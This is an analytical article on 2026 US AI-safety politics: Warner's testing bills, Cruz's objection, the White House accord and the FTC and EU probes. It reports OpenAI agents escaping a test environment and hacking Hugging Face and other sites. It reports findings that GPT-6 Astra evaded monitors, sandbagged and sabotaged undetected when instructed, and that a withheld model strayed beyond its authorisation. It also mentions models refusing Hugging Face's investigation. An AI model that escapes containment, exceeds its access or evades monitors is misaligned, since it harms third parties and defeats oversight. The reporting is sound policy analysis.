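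The voluntary system had already made testing hard to distinguish from approval. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before the general release of GPT-5.6. He did not say what they were. A company that keeps changing its product until officials are satisfied is in effect seeking their approval, even if the law does not require it.

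By September, Altman was complaining that Congress had done too little. He said in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected it to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he first testified in 2023. He thought lawmakers had struggled to keep up with the technology and to regulate it without slowing innovation. Lobbying probably played a part too, and Altman himself argued in June against one of the stricter options.

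### Trump's remark about controls

On the day Altman met the senators, Trump told reporters in the Oval Office, "We're looking at AI, we're looking at controls." He did not name a specific measure in the remarks that news outlets quoted. He said he did not want to restrict AI companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China", Kanchwala reported.

The American Bazaar presented Trump's comment as a response to the breach, but he did not mention it in the quoted words. He may have been thinking of the voluntary framework, which was due three days later. Altman and Trump both left room for some government control that week without endorsing a binding rule.

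### What OpenAI released in September

The administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, five weeks after Altman's visit. Altman called the review a "productive process" and told Axios that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it." The White House kept the framework private, so outsiders could not tell what the reviewers had tested or whether they had asked for changes.

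OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations first and to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It initially kept the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

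OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents had been working on when they escaped. Each model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

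These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests after learning how its agents had misbehaved, so a model could pass them and still break the rules in a different way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring software checks, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

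This makes some of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the monitors may also have missed more. The ExploitGym result is less open to this doubt because OpenAI measured whether the model tried to reach forbidden systems, which it can check without relying on the model's written reasoning.

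In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that changes at OpenAI had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception" (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI's findings support the claim about auditability. The claim about deception goes further than the company's evidence, because Astra evaded the monitors in tests where researchers had told it to, and it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Blumenthal was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures, which would make it harder for anyone else to settle the question.

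### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI decided not to release its newest Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Other coverage described the decision as a pause, which would leave open a later release.

Agents that exceeded their permissions had also caused the July breach. This time OpenAI found the problem before release and accepted a commercial cost. Altman had told Axios (2026) at the start of the month that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the pace from then on, and the decision is the best evidence that he meant it. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged for itself whether the model had met it, and a competitor under more financial pressure could choose a lower standard.

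### More incidents to come

Altman's answer on Capitol Hill in July, that there could be other hacked systems, was an understatement. By October, it was public that OpenAI models had reached sites belonging to the Australian government and had tried to get into one run by the US Department of Education, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). When Politico asked him that month whether he knew of any more hacks, he replied, "We are in the process of disclosing more incidents," and added that he knew of nothing else as severe as the cases already public.

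Some of the remaining cases involved security flaws. Altman said OpenAI gave the affected organisations time to fix them and often let those organisations decide whether to go public. Security researchers commonly allow this time because announcing a flaw early can help other attackers. But an embarrassed victim may never announce anything, so the public could miss some incidents. OpenAI can also report only what it finds, and in July it needed Hugging Face's help with that.

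Altman argued that OpenAI was being unusually open. He said many companies would not report a model that had logged in with a password somebody had posted on the web. When Politico brought up a lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, he said he lacked the legal knowledge to judge whether OpenAI was liable. He did think AI companies would need a liability framework, perhaps a new one that covered training.

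Altman declined to comment on three safety researchers who had reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. He said the company still believed in working with outside testers but expected them to respect confidentiality.

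## What did Warner say and do after the meetings?

Warner spent the rest of 2026 trying to make AI safety testing a legal requirement, but by early December he had not succeeded. Within a week of seeing Huang, he signed a letter to the Trump administration. In mid-September he argued on television for stronger rules, and he then introduced a tougher bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill on 29 September.

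Warner's clearest comment on either conversation came on 28 July, after he met Huang, when he told reporters he doubted that Washington could still stop the spread of open models. His later statements concern AI policy in general, so they are good evidence of what he wanted from the government but not of what Huang or Altman told him in private.

### The August letter to the administration

The letter is dated 3 August, six days after Huang's visit, and Warner's office released it the next day. Four other Democrats signed it: Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff, who had also met Huang on 28 July. The copy from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office (2026) lists six recipients: Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, science adviser Michael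 Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Altman had planned to see three of the six the week before. The senators didn't mention either executive or any of the July meetings.

They cited the July breach as "a dramatic example" of the risks of frontier models, and wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". But they gave the breach only a short paragraph, and none of their nine questions was about how OpenAI lost control of its agents.

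The senators spent most of the letter objecting to how the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models in June, with immediate effect and without a published standard. They argued that if companies could not predict when officials might cut off a model, developers would delay releases, customers would avoid building American models into important work, and allies would doubt that the models would be available when needed. The senators acknowledged that the administration might have had real security concerns, but complained that it had used export control powers, which Congress delegates to the executive branch, without keeping Congress properly informed.

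They warned that this uncertainty gave China an opening, because many Chinese models were cheap, easy to use and catching up with American ones. Both pieces of evidence they offered are weaker than they look.

The first was that the share price of a Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June restrictions. The senators did not name the lab, but said it was on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The description fits Zhipu, which made the model Hugging Face used. A rising share price shows that investors expected the lab to gain customers, not that customers had switched. The companies that two House committees studied later in the year chose Chinese models mostly for practical reasons, such as price and the freedom to adapt them. That investigation had started in April, before the restrictions.

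The second was Hugging Face. The senators said it "had to rely on a Chinese model" because American models refused to help it investigate the attack, and they suggested that American labs might be "overcorrecting" out of fear of the government. That may be partly true of Fable 5, since Anthropic had added a new filter to it before Commerce lifted the restrictions. But Hugging Face said Anthropic's Opus had refused too, and the restrictions never covered Opus. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards probably explain at least some of the refusals.

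The letter is consistent with Warner's doubts about restricting open models. The senators warned of censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property through Chinese models, but they proposed making American models more dependable rather than banning Chinese ones.

### What the senators asked

In several of the nine questions, the senators asked which standards officials used to decide that a model was a security risk, which laws allowed them to restrict it, and which agencies and officials made the decision. They asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to release, and whether it would treat developers with similar models alike. They also asked how a company could see the evidence, respond to it and appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the tests.

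In one question, the senators returned to Warner's concern in June that officials would press companies into changing their products. They asked which laws let officials demand changes to a model, formally or informally, particularly under the threat of export controls, and how the government recorded such demands to comply with federal records and freedom of information laws. A full answer might have revealed what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6 during its talks with the administration.

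The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. If the letter arrived the day it was released, the reply was due on 3 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same day, after a government review that outsiders could not examine. The administration had no legal duty to answer five members of the minority party. It could also have put the most useful details in the annex, where the public would not see them.

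In the longer term, the senators wanted Congress to write a public framework for evaluating frontier models into law, a position close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not mention Warner's testing bill or say how long a review should take. Leaving these out probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also left open the hardest question, whether the government should be able to stop a release.

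### Can the United States tighten safety without losing to China?

In an interview with Geoff Bennett on 15 September, Warner argued that the U.S. could strengthen AI safety (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). By then, AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns and some industry leaders were asking for stronger government oversight, but Congress had not agreed on any safeguards.

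The argument holds up well for a short test before release. Warner's July bill would have given the government a model 21 days before release, and the bill he introduced nine days after the interview would have raised that to 45 days. Zhipu reportedly took five months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If that is a fair measure of the American lead, 45 days is less than a third of it.

The waiting period would set a lab back less than that. It would delay a model's release but not the research behind the next one, so the lab could keep working while the government ran its tests. The delays would not accumulate, because each model would come out at most 45 days late. Companies also spend some of that time on their own checks. OpenAI still had one of the strongest models in the world after delaying Astra for several weeks to improve its safeguards. A developer would lose some revenue and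 early customer feedback.

A better objection is that the rules would mainly bind American companies. A Chinese developer that posts a model online has little reason to send it to a US agency first, and the United States would struggle to collect a fine. American businesses could then download an untested Chinese model while American developers waited for clearance to release theirs. The government can test Chinese models after their release, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done with DeepSeek, but by then people have already copied them.

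Warner thinks some safety measures have drawbacks. In March he said that a moratorium on new data centres would be "idiocy" and would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed one that day, to last until AI safeguards were in place. Opposing the moratorium is consistent with supporting pre-release tests, because a moratorium would limit the computing power available to every American developer for as long as it lasted, and a test would not.

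Controls on models still in development are a harder case. The July breach happened at that stage, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. If a regulator could order such pauses, the United States would lose research time that China might use. Warner could then no longer say that safety requires almost no sacrifice, though the loss might be worth it to stop another breach.

### A tougher bill in September

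On 24 September Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. "It feels like this issue has arrived," he told Virginia reporters that day, according to Belmore. He had a "basket full of legislation" on AI, and he saw local opposition to data centres in Virginia as part of the public unease about AI. He hoped to ask the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent that afternoon, though he expected to fail. He made the request on Tuesday 29 September instead.

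The new bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers, Roll Call reported. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

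This was a considerable change from July. Warner's first bill set no standard that a model had to meet, and it made incident reporting voluntary. It also gave the testing role to the National Security Agency, whose involvement he had strongly supported in June. The new bill gave that role to a Commerce Department board, which is closer to OpenAI's preference for civilian testers. This is weak evidence that Altman persuaded him, because Warner now had two co-authors and needed Republican votes, and either could explain the change. He told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that national security still "has to be dealt with", which suggests that he had postponed the subject rather than dropped it.

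The reporting rule would have been much more relevant to the July breach than anything in the first bill. If the escape that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May counted as an incident and started the 30-day clock, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 25 June, sixteen days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about the test environment before the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, though the report alone would not have fixed the problem.

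The 45-day rule would have helped less because, like the 21-day rule in the first bill, it would not have covered the unreleased prototype. The security controls might have made up for this if the board had used them to set rules for test environments.

### Why Cruz objected

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of differing state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He was working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

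His complaint about Commerce is hard to reconcile with what is known of the Senate negotiations. Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The sources were a Senate aide and a lobbyist. If Cruz was part of those talks, as seems likely, he was prepared to consider giving the department some new power. The dispute may have been more about who could check that power, and about state laws, than about whether Commerce should have it.

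Cruz also said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a point about the procedure, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill five days after he introduced it, without a committee hearing or amendments. But talks on the bipartisan alternative had stalled, and senators might not even be able to introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published the morning Cruz objected.

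Warner told the Senate that no member he had spoken to in either party thought it should do nothing. Some Republicans wanted action but disagreed about what kind. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory pre-deployment testing in a newspaper article the same day. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had introduced the forerunner of Warner's July bill with him in 2024, now preferred to start with rules the industry could accept for itself and perhaps some form of certification.

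On 1 October Warner promised to keep pushing the bill and said he expected Congress to stay away until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate had just passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. So he could still get legislation through a Republican Senate, at least on less contested subjects.

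### The White House accord

While Cruz was blocking the bill, Trump was hosting AI industry leaders for lunch, including Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. That day's voluntary commitments are known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

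The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed steps each would take. They added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised the promise of internal controls and outside review but did not commit to any legislation. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

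Warner's bill was in effect the alternative to the accord. Both called for safety measures inside companies, but Warner wanted the government to set and enforce them. Speaking for the bill that day, Schatz argued against relying on promises. He said the companies were heading towards some of the largest stock market flotations in history, and he doubted that they would put safety ahead of the share price. His argument applies even to honest executives, who can sincerely promise to hold back an unsafe model and still come under pressure from investors to decide that it is safe enough.

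The best argument for the accord is that the companies could start at once, while Warner's board would first have had to hire staff and write its standards. OpenAI had also just shown that a company could restrain itself by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, though nothing would have stopped it from releasing the model.

### Financing, military families and outages

In November, Warner went beyond safety testing and led a bipartisan bill to examine how the AI industry pays for its expansion, according to a list of news and press releases in *Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. Politico's Victoria Guida reported that the senators wanted more information on the web of funding behind AI. Her article's headline quoted "systemic risk", economists' term for the danger that losses in one part of the financial system will spread to the rest.

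The subject concerns both executives he was due to meet in July, because Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which depends heavily on its chips. When a supplier helps finance its customers, trouble at one company can quickly spread to the other. Warner was in a stronger position here than on safety testing, because he is a senior member of the Banking Committee and this time had Republican support. However, the bill would not help keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

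Warner also worked with Anthropic, one of the companies he wanted to regulate, to launch an AI tool to help military families find support services. The launch followed a discussion he held with families in Hampton Roads, Virginia, in June. The project was modest and had an obvious public use, but it gave one of OpenAI's main rivals favourable publicity alongside a senator who was writing rules for both companies. Anthropic already supported mandatory testing, so there is no sign that Warner softened his position for the company.

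On 17 November Warner issued a statement on widespread network failures that had affected banks, technology companies and government systems. He said he understood why Americans were concerned (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages*, 2026). His office filed the statement under artificial intelligence on his website, but that is not evidence that AI caused the failures.

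A week later, some of Warner's allies went further than he had in July. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that recent advances raised doubts about whether future models could be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Kelly, who had signed the August letter, calling for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies". Schatz thought it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the following year. Sanders wanted Congress to halt advanced AI development.

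Kelly's proposal addresses the main weakness of pre-release testing, which is that it starts only once a model is finished. An examiner working inside OpenAI in May might have seen the agents' first escapes, which such testing would have missed. But this supervision would be far more intrusive, and the government would need enough qualified people to do it.

### Huang's testimony in December

The Banking Committee finally questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Warner is a member, but the hearing was about chip exports, not the open-weight models he and Huang had discussed in July. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said in his opening statement that the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

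Senators of both parties asked how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. They also questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, one of its former executives. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) described her as suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, who had been trying to get Huang to testify since June, said the main question was how he had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

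According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang admitted to Scott that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His admission weakens the case for relying on chip controls to slow Chinese AI developers, although smugglers probably cannot supply as many chips as an open market would, or sell them as cheaply.

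Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive by the time he testified, three weeks after resigning. He told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Two days before the hearing, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than eleven hours.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. Scott said he would demand that the company preserve all its relevant records. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. By contrast, when Huang visited Warner's office in July, he was not under oath, and Warner called his argument compelling.

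### Investigations of OpenAI

OpenAI also faced more official scrutiny, though most of it did not come from Warner. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Greg Casar both sent Altman critical letters, which he had no legal duty to answer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had more power. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

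The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a company misleading customers about its safeguards. That power fits the July breach less well because the main victim was another company that had no part in OpenAI's test.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters wrote on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Union's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web. The act might therefore have the same gap as Warner's July bill, which applied to a model's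 release but not to what happened before it.

### What the government had done by December

In early December, companies could still decline the government's tests. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

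| | Warner's July bill | Warner's September bill | In place by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Mandatory, 21 days, for the NSA | Mandatory, 45 days, for a Commerce Department board | Voluntary, up to 30 days before the first limited release |
| Standards for developers | Voluntary guidance after testing | Enforceable technical standards and security controls | Voluntary commitments, with minimum standards to follow |
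| Incident reports | Voluntary | Mandatory within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent security threat | Apparently no general federal duty |
| Safety work inside companies | Not covered | Mandatory safety plans | Six companies promised safety teams and outside auditors |

Warner had got little on access before release beyond what was already in Trump's June order. The administration's system offered a slightly longer review than his July bill, but only for models whose developers volunteered. He had also wanted an official channel for reporting accidents, but the public still depended largely on what companies and their victims chose to disclose.

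The accord goes further than his July bill in one respect, because auditors and safety teams can examine how a company runs its tests, including tests of models it never means to sell, which is where OpenAI's controls failed. How much they achieve will depend on what the auditors may see and publish, and on what happens to a company that ignores them. Warner's September bill would have addressed some of the same issues with legally binding rules.
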